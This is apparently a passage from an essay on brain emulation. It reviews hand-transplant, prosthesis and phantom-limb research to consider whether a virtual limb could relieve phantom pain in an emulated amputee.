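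The almost immediate relief can't have come from feeling in the new hand, because nerves regrow at only about 2 mm a day. A nerve cut 20 cm from the fingertips would take roughly 100 days to reach them. The relief might have come from the sight of a hand, from expectation, from drugs given around the operation, or from the surgeons' repair of the cut nerves. If the repair caused it, giving a copied brain a virtual hand would not be equivalent to the transplant.

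*Phantom finger phenomena and the effects of toe-to-finger transplantation* also suggests that the new part may not be what removes phantom sensations. Surgeons used toes to replace some of the fingers that patients had lost in accidents. Among the missing fingers with phantom sensations, the sensations disappeared immediately in about half of those that were replaced and about half of those that were not. Thirteen of the 76 patients acquired phantom toes. No patient had severe phantom pain, so the study provides little evidence about relieving it.

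The evidence is better that a copied amputee could learn to feel the new limb. Scientific American's *Hand Transplants Demonstrate the Nervous System's Amazing Adaptability* describes David Savage, who received a hand transplant after almost 35 years without the hand. Four months later he could feel a light touch near the base of the thumb, and brushing his new palm activated the hand area of his brain. *Changes in primary somatosensory cortex following allogeneic hand transplantation* (Philip, Valyear and colleagues, 2022) reports that this area responded to touch, though only weakly, in all five people tested who had a transplanted or reattached hand.

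*Where Do We Stand for Nerve Regeneration and Functional Recovery* reports that transplant patients usually regain the ability to feel pain and temperature within the first few months, while fine touch and movement can take years. An emulation of an amputee could be given all of these in the first second, but here too a gradual start would probably be safer.

The copy might also feel two hands at first, a phantom and a virtual one. *Myoelectric motor execution and sensory training to treat chronic pain and paralysis* (Kristoffersen, Munoz-Novoa and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in a 72-year-old man whose surgeons had reattached his severed arm. The arm had almost no feeling, and he couldn't move its hand. When he tried, he sometimes felt a phantom hand move away from the real one. His chronic pain did not clearly improve over 18 training sessions. A limb that looks right is evidently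 not enough to prevent pain, though his repaired nerves could also have been causing it.

People who get an advanced prosthesis years after an amputation give more reason for hope. *Neuromusculoskeletal Arm Prostheses* describes three people with artificial arms fixed to the bone and connected to implanted electrodes. Each person's phantom hand lined up with the artificial hand when they wore it. The two who had previously had phantom pain both said it had stopped completely. But one man's pain had already eased when surgeons attached the arm to the bone, before he had the electrodes.

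Some copied amputees might not want the new limb. Jeff Kepner received two hands in 2009 that never worked. *Man with a Double Hand Transplant Says He ‘Can Do Absolutely Nothing’* (Sifferlin and Toh, 2016) reports him saying that he had been 75% functional with prostheses and was now at 0%. He would have the hands removed if he could, but didn't want more operations. According to *La fin préméditée d'une greffe de main* in Le Quotidien du Médecin, Clint Hallam, the first modern hand transplant patient, told reporters that he felt "mentally detached" from his new hand. Surgeons later removed it at his request. Removing a virtual hand would take no surgery, so operators should let a copy try one and give it up if it wants to.

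For a copy of the man with the electric zapper, the engineers could add the missing foot gradually and then wait at least a month, because his severe attacks come about once a month. If the attacks never returned, the cause was probably the nerve they had left out, or else the new foot was supplying what his brain had lacked. If an attack did return, they could briefly turn off the foot's signals. If the attack continued, that would suggest a cause in the brain, and the copy could then choose between a simulated painkiller and having connections weakened, which is riskier.
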